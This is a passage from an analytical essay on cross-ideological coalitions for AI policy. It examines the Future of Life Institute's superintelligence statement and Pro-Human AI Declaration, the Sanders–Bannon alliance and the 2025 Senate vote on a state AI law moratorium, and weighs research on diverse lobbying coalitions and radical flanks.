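In *Strange Bedfellows*, Phinney (2017) used the American welfare reform of 1996 to develop a theory of why unlike partners help. Groups that represented poor people made up for having little money by lobbying with very different organisations. Such partners can pool their skills and contacts, and their agreement is more credible because they don't share a single interest. Their coalition is also hard to hold together, so the effort of doing so shows that they care about the issue. This last advantage is weak for the October 2025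 statement, since signing 30 words takes almost no effort, but stronger for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which took several workshops.

### Different industries and different parties

Lorenz tested whether diverse support helps a bill advance, using 4,757 bills that members of Congress introduced between 2005 and 2014. For each bill, he counted the distinct industries and causes among the supporting organisations and subtracted the number among the opponents. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a doctors' association, an insurer and a patients' group count as three. He checked whether a committee had considered amendments to the bill or sent it on to the full chamber, steps that most bills never reach.

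Bills backed by a wider range of interests were more likely to be considered in committee. Bills one standard deviation above average diversity had a chance of consideration about 9 percentage points higher than bills one standard deviation below, a gap of about 18 interests. Campaign contributions made little difference, and coalitions that were larger but no more diverse did slightly worse. The estimates imply that when supporters already outnumber opponents, adding an organisation from an interest already on the list lowers the odds of consideration by about 1%, while adding one from a new interest raises them by about 2%. On that basis, FLI gained more from the teachers' and actors' unions than it would have from two more AI safety groups.

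The sponsor's position mattered far more than the coalition's diversity. A bill from a majority-party member of the relevant committee had about 12 times the odds of one from a minority-party member outside it. Diversity probably helps committee chairs choose among their own party's bills, and is unlikely to be enough to advance a bill sponsored by someone like Sanders, who sits with the Senate minority. Lorenz also found that diversity helped more under divided government, when a bill needs support from both parties. But Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House when FLI launched its statement.

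In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK, and measured how far each got the policy it wanted. Diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but less successful on issues that attracted little. Junk had expected this, reasoning that policymakers worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, and that competition gives unlike partners a reason to overcome their differences. AI attracts plenty of lobbying, so her result is fairly encouraging for FLI.

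But a coalition can contain many industries without crossing party lines. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, tested organisational diversity and bipartisanship separately on nearly 350 rules that American federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), she gives Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as an example of organisational diversity, and the ACLU working with the National Rifle Association as an example of bipartisanship. She used plagiarism software to measure how much wording from a coalition's public comments ended up in the final rule. Organisationally diverse coalitions had significantly more influence, but bipartisan ones didn't.

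This finding is discouraging for an alliance between Sanders and Bannon, though it isn't a very strong test of one. Dwidar says that most of the coalitions consisted of nonpartisan groups, alone or with groups from one party, so few resembled her example with the rifle association. Agency officials also don't stand for election, and they need less political cover than a senator does. Her explanation is that diverse organisations bring together better information without the divisions that partisanship creates, but a 30-word sentence contains very little information of that sort.

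*Party Differences in Response to Interest Group Signals*, a master's thesis (Love, 2021), comes closest to addressing ideologically mixed support in Congress. Love used organisations' positions on more than 6,000 bills from 2007 to 2017, and placed organisations and legislators on the same left-right scale. Love counted only positions that an organisation had taken before a legislator cosponsored a bill, so that groups following a legislator's lead wouldn't distort the result.

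As a bill's supporters became more ideologically diverse, Democrats became less likely to cosponsor it and Republicans more likely. For example, the US Chamber of Commerce and some labour unions supported a 2011 bill to cancel several pollution rules, while environmental groups opposed it. Eighty-six Republicans and 18 Democrats cosponsored the bill. Love argues that Democrats have more trouble telling which groups to trust because they hear from many single-issue groups that often contradict one another. If the pattern extends to AI, a list of signatories that runs from Sanders to Bannon should appeal more to Republican legislators than to Democratic ones.

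None of these researchers measured whether legislators or their voters disliked a particular partner. The Chamber of Commerce and a labour union are far apart politically, but neither has Bannon's criminal record. Even without Bannon, FLI's declaration has the diversity that Lorenz and Junk found useful, since its backers include teachers, actors, evangelicals and family-policy conservatives. He adds an audience more than an industry or a cause.

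### Whether success attracts diverse partners

A further difficulty is that organisations choose which bills to support. If they prefer bills that already look likely to succeed, diverse coalitions will have a good record even if diversity does nothing. Suppose that committees consider 40% of promising bills and 10% of weak ones, regardless of who supports them, and that diverse coalitions form mostly behind the promising ones. (The numbers are invented.)

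| Bills | With a diverse coalition | With a narrow coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 100 promising bills | 24 of 60 considered | 16 of 40 considered |
| 100 weak bills | 2 of 20 considered | 8 of 80 considered |
| All 200 | 26 of 80, or 33% | 24 of 120, or 20% |

Diverse coalitions appear to have an advantage of 12.5 percentage points, more than Lorenz's 9, without having influenced anybody.

Phinney found that diverse coalitions form more often when an issue is prominent, its consequences are uncertain and the two sides are closely matched. Lorenz controlled for prominence and closeness, but had no good measure of uncertainty. He also considered whether a bill's progress might attract diverse supporters, and thought this unlikely to explain his result because new kinds of supporters would have to keep joining without new kinds of opponents. That's reasonable, but his 9-point estimate is still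 better read as an upper-end guess at diversity's effect than as a measurement of it.

### The 99 to 1 vote

The clearest case in AI policy came almost four months before FLI's statement. Texas senator Ted Cruz championed a provision in Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reported.

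The margin greatly overstates how much senators agreed. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost, and the only vote against removal came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes Cruz acknowledging that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". The events of the previous few days are better evidence of what influenced senators.

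The moratorium was already at risk of being removed. On 27 June The Texas Tribune (2025) named Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the moratorium's most ardent opponents. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four Republican votes would be just enough to remove it if every Democrat voted the same way. The legal blog Inside Privacy also counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and state legislators from all 50 states among the opponents.

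Blackburn then nearly saved the moratorium by agreeing with Cruz over the weekend to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws, including ones on children's online safety. Without her, the opponents would have needed another Republican, such as Susan Collins, who co-sponsored the final amendment.

At 8 a.m. on the Monday, Mike Davis, a conservative activist and lawyer for Trump, phoned Bannon and asked to take over the first hour of *War Room* to attack the moratorium. Bannon also disliked the moratorium, but he told The Verge that this was a lot to ask (*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*). The two men and their guests spent hours denouncing an "AI amnesty" for technology companies. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times, or about 90 times per senator. He and Bannon's allies also offered Blackburn support if she abandoned the deal.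 By the end of the day, she was leading the effort to remove the moratorium.

*Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws* describes Bannon and Davis as the main drivers of the backlash that preceded Blackburn's reversal. The privacy professionals' association IAPP says instead that she appears to have changed her mind because of a letter from 130 organisations, which pointed out that the compromise protected state laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Those words could still have blocked state laws on children's safety, and Blackburn abandoned the compromise when Cruz wouldn't remove them.

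Some of the most specific evidence for Bannon's influence comes from Davis and Bannon, who had an interest in claiming credit. Cruz's account isn't reliable either. He blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, but didn't mention the Republican officials who had opposed him. I can't confidently pick a single cause, but the two explanations fit together fairly well, with the letter giving Blackburn a good objection and the conservative campaign making it safer for her to act on it. While David Sacks and the commerce secretary were pressing for the moratorium, Davis also texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral, according to an Associated Press story carried by Cheddar.

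If that's right, Bannon helped by giving Blackburn, a Republican, political cover from her own side, much as respected conservatives did for prison reform. None of these accounts suggests that she needed to see him alongside a Democrat. The task was also easier than FLI's, because removing the moratorium left existing law unchanged, whereas a prohibition on superintelligence would need new law or a president willing to act.

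Even this success was partial. IAPP reported that by June 2026 Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine limits on state AI laws with rules on children's safety. Three months later she was on the programme of FLI's Pro-Human Assembly, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Politicians can evidently appear at a mixed coalition's events without adopting its position in negotiations.

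### Bills since the statement

Congress has passed no law like the one FLI's statement calls for. Bannon has gone further than signing statements by publicly backing a proposal from Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democratic congresswoman, to halt the construction of new data centres. But in early September 2026 Sanders's bill still had no Senate co-sponsors, and the House version had the support of 14 Democrats, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*. Despite Bannon's backing, neither bill had gained a Republican supporter in Congress. Bipartisan measures on narrower subjects, such as data centres' energy use and exports of AI chips, had made more progress, though none had become law.

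At the assembly on 15 September, Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence the following week. He and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month. According to Reason's November 2026 article, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A person could support FLI's sentence and object to any of these details.

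The act had not become law by early December. By then, Casar had named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders was still asking for the full ban and called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech that Newsweek reported in December.

The bill's lack of success is weak evidence about the effect of Bannon's involvement, because the bill was unlikely to pass anyway. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections, and that Congress would probably spend the short session afterwards on the Pentagon's budget. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was open to some guardrails but ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying "We will lose the race." His objection was to the policy, so changing the list of supporters wouldn't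 have addressed it.

### The same sentence, different remedies

At the assembly, Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon expected legislation to be "enormously complicated and take a while" and preferred an order from Trump. Both positions fit the 2025 statement, which doesn't specify who should impose the prohibition.

This vagueness makes the statement easier to sign but harder for a legislator to use. A Republican considering Sanders's bill would get only limited cover from Bannon's signature, since Bannon could truthfully say he had asked for something else. To provide more cover, Bannon would have to endorse the bill itself. A Democrat might be reluctant to praise an executive order that Trump's officials would enforce and a later president could cancel. The two remedies could be combined, with Trump acting first and Congress following, but Sanders's and Bannon's supporters each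 have reason to distrust the other man's approach.

Bannon has mostly worked separately with other conservatives. In May 2026 he was one of more than 60 Trump allies who wrote to the president asking that the most powerful AI models be tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Trump later signed a pared-back order on AI oversight that was at least a step in that direction, although the timing doesn't prove that the letter caused it. An appeal from Trump's own supporters was probably more useful than one with Sanders's name on it would have been, since Trump tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats.

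Appeals to the president haven't produced a prohibition either. The day before the assembly, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity "a hoax". He announced an AI task force in October, the Washington Examiner reported, and said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

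### The silence of the 2028 candidates

Democrats who may run for president in 2028 have been wary of Sanders's position too. Axios reporters asked nearly 20 of them whether they supported his call for AI chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*). None embraced it, and only one answered directly. About half didn't respond, including Kamala Harris, Newsom and Pete Buttigieg.

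Nobody Axios quoted cited Bannon, or any of Sanders's other allies, as a reason. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising the proposal, and his complaint was about its content: "A pause is fine — but then what?" Ocasio-Cortez was leading the House data-centre bill that Bannon supported, but her chief of staff declined to comment on halting the technology. She could evidently accept his support on one AI policy without committing herself on another.

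Some of the silent candidates may still have worried about appearing beside Bannon and preferred not to say so. That's unlikely for Newsom, who had invited Bannon onto his own podcast. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, speculated that the candidates were waiting for the results of the November midterms, which seems more plausible.

Lawmakers may also change their minds if voters do. In late 2025, most Democrats whom reporters asked about Sanders's data-centre moratorium rejected it. By the 2026 campaign, a Fox News poll had found that 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their community, and candidates from both parties were proposing pauses in their states. One of them, Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium.

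## Ways organisers can limit the damage

Organisers decide whom to invite, what the text says and how the names appear, though they can't control hostile columnists or cautious presidential candidates. They can accept anyone who agrees with the text, exclude certain people regardless of what they would sign, or help each camp publish its own statement. Each policy has supporters in the AI safety movement, but much of the debate has taken place on online forums and rests on very little data.

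### Whom to accept

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, has argued for working with conservatives who agree about AI. He is both a conservative and a member of the AI safety community. In September 2025 he spoke against superintelligence at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, where Bannon gave closing remarks. When users of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, debated the conference in a thread titled *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, Miller told them that national conservatives had substantial influence in Washington, and that anyone who cared more about AI safety than about "partisan politics or leftist virtue-signaling" should look for common ground with them.

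On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* calls "ideological discomfort" essential to a broad coalition. It cites the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who it says worked with white supremacists against Putin. But Navalny's case also shows the reputational risk. For more than two months in 2021, Amnesty International stopped calling him a prisoner of conscience because of his past nationalist remarks, at a time when he needed its support.

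A better argument for accepting everyone is that the rule is easy to state and defend. If anyone who agrees with the text may sign, a signature implies agreement with the text and nothing more. If FLI had turned Bannon away because of his politics, readers could reasonably have assumed that it found everyone else's politics acceptable. But this rule only justifies accepting a signature, not seeking one or putting the name near the top of a press release.

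In the LessWrong thread, the commenter dr_s gave two reasons for keeping Trump's movement out: complicity in what the commenter regarded as illegal acts by people in power, and unreliability. Many of the complaints at the conference were about AI models with "woke" values, which a company could address by releasing a more conservative chatbot. The movement was also loyal to Trump above all, so if he changed his mind, most of these allies could be lost at once. dr_s would happily have worked with the Catholic Church, whose views seemed more consistent.

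This prediction looks wrong about Bannon, who has opposed Trump's AI policy for more than a year. It may be right about less committed people, since Republicans overall have become more favourable to AI companies since 2024. Even if Bannon stays opposed, an organiser who features him may have to answer for remarks like the one he made at the conference, where he said he didn't want "a bunch of folks on the spectrum in Silicon Valley" making decisions for Americans.

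The main difficulty with exclusion is where to draw the line. A rule based on politics would destroy the breadth that makes a cross-ideological statement interesting, but a rule based on conduct or interests need not. For example, an organiser could refuse anyone who has admitted to defrauding a campaign's donors. This would keep Bannon out and let Beck in without judging conservatism. However, the statement would lose Bannon's audience, which probably mattered in the fight over state AI laws.

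Supporters of separate statements point out that the camps worry about AI for different reasons. A reader commenting at Transformer argued that both extinction and permanent dependence on government payments would horrify the populist right if campaigners described them in its language. Amy Kremer gave a similar reason for relaunching Humans First as a conservative group. Separate statements let each side use its own words, but readers no longer see the two sides agreeing.

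### How FLI drafted the declaration

The Pro-Human AI Declaration was open to political opponents but closed to the AI industry. Tina Nguyen gave the fullest account of the drafting in The Verge, and the Institute for Family Studies, which signed the declaration, shared her report on its site.

Max Tegmark held a trial meeting in Manhattan, then brought about 90 people, whom he had invited himself, to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. (Nguyen places the meeting early in the month, but *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* dates it to 26–28 January.) The participants included church leaders, union representatives, conservative academics and the progressives who had recruited Bernie Sanders to run for president. None knew who else was coming. The guest list remains private, and they met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said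 it.

If FLI had not kept the guest list secret, a union could have refused to come unless a particular broadcaster stayed away, and the broadcaster could have done the same to the union. People who might have objected to each other's names on a list met in person and found that they agreed about children, weapons and legal rights for machines. Joe Allen, who attended, was surprised by how quickly they agreed. Emilia Javorsky of FLI kept hearing guests say that they would never get to argue about anything else if they got AI wrong.

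Surprising guests in this way could easily have backfired, since someone who feels tricked into a meeting may blame the organiser. FLI reduced that risk by asking them to attend before asking them to endorse anything publicly. Five weeks passed between the end of the meeting and the launch on 4 March, so guests had time to withdraw after seeing what sort of coalition they were joining. Some people who signed the 2025 statement before its launch may not have had that chance. Randi Weingarten couldn't attend, but she had talked to Tegmark over several months and helped to draft the text.

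Even the least popular item won the approval of 94% of attendees, all but about five of the 90 people in the room. That is impressive for such a mixed group, but they had all accepted an invitation from FLI to discuss the dangers of AI. In the February poll, 69% of voters supported the least popular principle. The 94% figure is good evidence that the participants could work together, but much weaker evidence about the camps they came from.

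Keeping companies out of the drafting broke with FLI's past practice. In 2017 it published 23 principles for AI research at a conference in Asilomar, California, and the endorsers included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Anthony Aguirre told The Verge that the new declaration wasn't an attempt to redo those principles, because former colleagues now ran companies that were racing each other.

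The exclusion applied more to drafting the declaration than to endorsing it. By 5 December 2026, the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* listed Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, among its four featured endorsers. This is probably the better arrangement, because executives can weaken rules they help write but not a finished text they endorse. But critics of the 2023 extinction statement distrusted executives' signatures as well as their influence, and they could make the same complaint again.

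Alan Minsky, who runs Progressive Democrats of America and was at the meeting, told The Verge that he couldn't foresee political opposition to the declaration from left or right, but conservative critics were attacking it within weeks. The meeting built trust among the people who attended, but it couldn't build trust among outsiders, who saw only the text and the signatories' names.

### What the text asks people to endorse

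A narrow text limits what a signature implies. If a statement covers only superintelligence, a critic can't fairly claim that Hinton has endorsed Bannon's views on immigration. A narrow text also gives potential signatories fewer reasons to refuse.

The LessWrong essay *AI safety can't afford a second cause* argues that the whole AI safety movement should stay out of unrelated political debates. It compares advocates to an astronomer who warns of an approaching asteroid and then posts about zoning reform between television appearances. Viewers would wonder how seriously she took the asteroid. Advocates can't avoid the politics of computing power, licences and treaties, because their proposals involve all three, but opinions on the Middle East or housing put off potential allies for no gain.

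The essay uses climate change as a warning, because it became a partisan cause despite its universal message. It blames industries that spent decades presenting the issue as left-wing, solutions that resembled what the left already wanted, and activists who commented on every other cause. This account is plausible but oversimplified. A commenter pointed out that almost half the potential voters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, favour climate action. And if hostile industries did much of the damage, a narrow text can't fully protect a statement.

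Because the declaration has 33 principles, few signatories could be expected to like every word. They therefore agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, and FLI alone signed the preamble. This makes the declaration easier to sign, but it also lets a signatory disown any single principle, including the one on superintelligence.

An organiser could limit a statement to one subject and still say which body should act and what it should do. This would give readers something to judge besides the signatories' names. Some people would refuse to sign the more specific text, and it would be useful for organisers to learn this before lawmakers do.

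### Whom to invite, and in what order to list them

Organisers can balance invitations so that readers don't infer that a proposal belongs to one side. The evidence that this works is indirect. Rice's name can offset Bannon's only for readers who notice both, so balance depends on how well known the signatories are as well as how many come from each side. Ten little-known Democratic officials wouldn't offset one broadcaster named in the headline.

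Weingarten also gave a political reason for balance. She thought her teachers' union could press lawmakers about child safety on its own, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, churches and some allies from the other party joined in. This fits the research on diverse coalitions fairly well, though that research supports adding new kinds of organisation more than adding the other party.

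The order of names affects which ones people notice. No experiment appears to have varied the order on a statement like this, so the best evidence is how newspapers picked names from FLI's press releases. The declaration's site lists the signatories as Bengio, Bannon, Rice, Suleyman "and 904 more". FLI evidently thinks that giving Bannon this prominence helps, but a visitor who reads only the four names sees him as a quarter of the coalition, when he is one of 908 people.

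Listing signatories alphabetically wouldn't have made Bannon less prominent. Among the best-known signatories of the 2025 statement, he would have come second, after Daron Acemoğlu and just before Beck. Grouping people by field, with scientists first, would do more to stop readers taking a broadcaster as a representative of the science. Editors would probably still put Bannon in the headline.

### Letting signatories explain themselves

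Signatories can address the suspicion that they must share other views or motives by each explaining why they signed. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, attached a statement to the declaration. The statement supports the spirit of the principles but adds that work is essential to human dignity and that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable. It then lists eight policies, starting with stronger labour rights. Union members can see why the institute joined without guessing whether it now agrees with Bannon.

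The Leiden Declaration, a text about AI and mathematics with 4,443 signatories, prints some signatories' comments beside their names. This would suit a cross-ideological statement well, because readers could see whether people had independent reasons for signing or whether many gave the same reason in the same words.

How much such notes would help is uncertain. Few people who see a headline will read them, and Loury's work suggests that a disclaimer can draw attention to an association. Signatories are probably safer explaining their own reasons for signing than commenting on Bannon. Organisers should also expect some explanations to conflict and opponents to quote them, though a coalition that breaks up over its members' published reasons would probably have had trouble anyway.

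### Errors in the list

False signatures damage trust in the organiser and give people a reason to doubt the genuine names. FLI learned this in March 2023, when it published its pause letter before it had checked the list properly. Early versions included Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Neither had signed, and LeCun said publicly that he disagreed with the letter. FLI stopped showing new signatures while it caught up on checking them.

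The Future of Life Institute says it now puts every published signature on its open letters through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by its vetting team. It marks a name as verified if it has contacted the person directly or can link to a public declaration of support. For the 2026 declaration, it also asks endorsers to use an institutional email address.

These checks can't settle whether a person has authority to sign for an organisation, or which organisation the person represents. When the declaration came out, FLI told The Verge that the AFL-CIO had signed. The actual signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity, and The Verge published a correction. The mistake was much less embarrassing than listing Xi, and no public quarrel seems to have followed, but it exaggerated the support of a federation that represents millions of workers. Even after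 the correction, The Dossier included the AFL-CIO among the signatories when it attacked the movement.

Even careful organisers should expect mistakes in a long list. The declaration now lists 313 organisations. If each had an independent 1% chance of being listed wrongly, the chance of at least one error would be 96%. At 0.1% each, it would still be 27%. It therefore makes sense to phone the few dozen most newsworthy signatories before a launch, ask each for the exact name to print, and correct any errors in the rest of the list quickly and openly.

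### When critics demand a disavowal

An organiser that features Bannon should decide before the launch how to respond when a journalist asks it to condemn him. A prepared answer can keep an attack from taking over the discussion, though no experiment seems to have tested this approach on this kind of statement.

Improvised answers to criticism have a poor record. When conservatives attacked Humans First, the Center for AI Safety quickly said that effective altruism should have less influence, but the attacks went on for months. Russell did better in 1955 because he had opposed Communist politics for decades and could explain why he wanted Communists on his list.

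FLI could reasonably answer that it invited people from both parties, that everyone on the list agrees with the statement, and that it takes no position on their other views. It could give the same answer if a conservative asked about Rice. An organiser who apologises for Bannon to a left-wing newspaper will soon have to explain the apology to conservative outlets such as *War Room*.

An organiser's response to criticism of a signatory has to match its policy on who can sign. An organiser that promises to accept anyone can't easily remove a signatory when the criticism becomes uncomfortable. To keep that option, it should say in advance what would justify removal, such as misrepresenting the statement or using it to raise money. Otherwise, removing one signatory will encourage critics to ask for more removals.

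### A letter for one camp

Humans First's May 2026 letter to Trump is an example of a separate statement. It went out on a Friday, and Axios reported on it on Monday, 18 May. More than 60 Trump supporters signed, including Bannon and Kremer. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* counted around three dozen church leaders, so more than half the signatories may have been clergy.

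The signatories asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous AI systems before companies deploy them. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes their warning that no private corporation should have "unilateral authority" to deploy such technology. Axios reported that they compared the most powerful models to nuclear systems and aviation, and complained about "unelected elites" who experiment on the public. They also praised Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" and presented the request as part of America First. Rice could have agreed with most of the policy, but it is hard to imagine her signing a statement that included the praise.

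The point of publishing the letter separately was to flatter Trump. A Republican could read it without wondering what Sanders would get out of it, and Trump could accept the request as advice from people who had supported him for years. The policy was also popular with Republican voters. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) cites an FLI poll in which 79% of them wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security. The letter was useful mainly as a sign that well-known supporters would defend Trump if he acted.

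Trump later issued an order on AI oversight, which is some evidence that this approach could work. But the order was weaker than the signatories wanted, and lobbying by technology executives seems to have had more influence on it.

The letter did nothing to persuade Democrats that concern about AI crosses party lines, because a Democratic senator would have seen 60 Trump supporters petitioning Trump. It also wasn't completely separate from the mixed coalition. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of FLI among the signatories, along with Miller and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies. They may all have been sincere conservatives, but their names made it easier for critics to ask whether AI safety groups were behind the letter.

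AI company staff published another single-camp letter in July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all 1,134 signatories, including Dario Amodei, worked at companies building frontier AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Their support was notable even without a broadcaster's signature, because their own employers were racing to develop AI. Readers who thought the companies wanted to shape their own regulation could still discount the letter.

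Between October 2025 and July 2026, these campaigns made three different requests. FLI wanted a prohibition on superintelligence, Trump's supporters wanted testing and approval, and the company staff wanted tools to slow automated AI development. A legislator could support all three, but could also use the differences as an excuse to wait. The rival Leave campaigns in the Brexit referendum didn't have this problem, because the ballot paper gave them a common demand. Organisers of separate AI statements would have to agree on a common demand themselves, perhaps by including an identical sentence in each statement and publishing them all on the same day. That would still show some of the breadth of support that a joint statement shows, without asking anyone to sign alongside an opponent.

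### Would Bannon help more from a distance?

Research on social movements suggests another possible benefit of separation. A movement's radical flank, a group with more extreme aims or methods than the others, might make the whole movement look unreasonable, or make its moderates look sensible by contrast.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people, the first about animal rights and the second about climate change. They tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate one. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description never changed. The researchers varied whether the first group had moderate or radical aims, and whether it held peaceful marches or used methods such as damaging property.

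| Judgement of the moderate group | After a group with radical tactics | After a group with moderate tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (seven-point scale) | 5.25 | 5.01 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 73.2 | 69.3 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale) | 53.1 | 48.9 |
| How radical its tactics seemed, climate (100-point scale) | 14.9 | 19.1 |

Support for the moderates rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, a small effect that did not depend on participants' party. The first group's tactics caused the change, while its aims had no significant effect.

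Other studies are less encouraging. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people fake newspaper articles about a dispute over sustainable food at a British university and a campaign against fracking in the US. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in one experiment, but in the other its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics, including inflammatory rhetoric, lowered support for the cause. A moderate group can therefore gain support from the contrast with radicals while its cause loses support.

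A shared list probably loses any such gain. Simpson and colleagues presented the two groups as distinct, and warned that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents convinced the public that the groups were really one. FLI itself gives the public that impression when it prints Bannon's name beside Bengio's.

Still, this is a weak reason to publish separately, because Bannon isn't a radical flank in the sense that mattered in the experiments. He signs letters and hosts a show, and most people who distrust him do so because of his politics and criminal convictions. His camp's demand in May was milder than FLI's. If scientists gain by contrast with anyone, it is more likely to be with people who use violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and AI safety groups condemned, and argues that before sounding the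 alarm, the movement should have built a coalition that could turn public anger into politics. A list that includes Bannon could help with that, since some of the angriest people trust him more than they trust any scientist.
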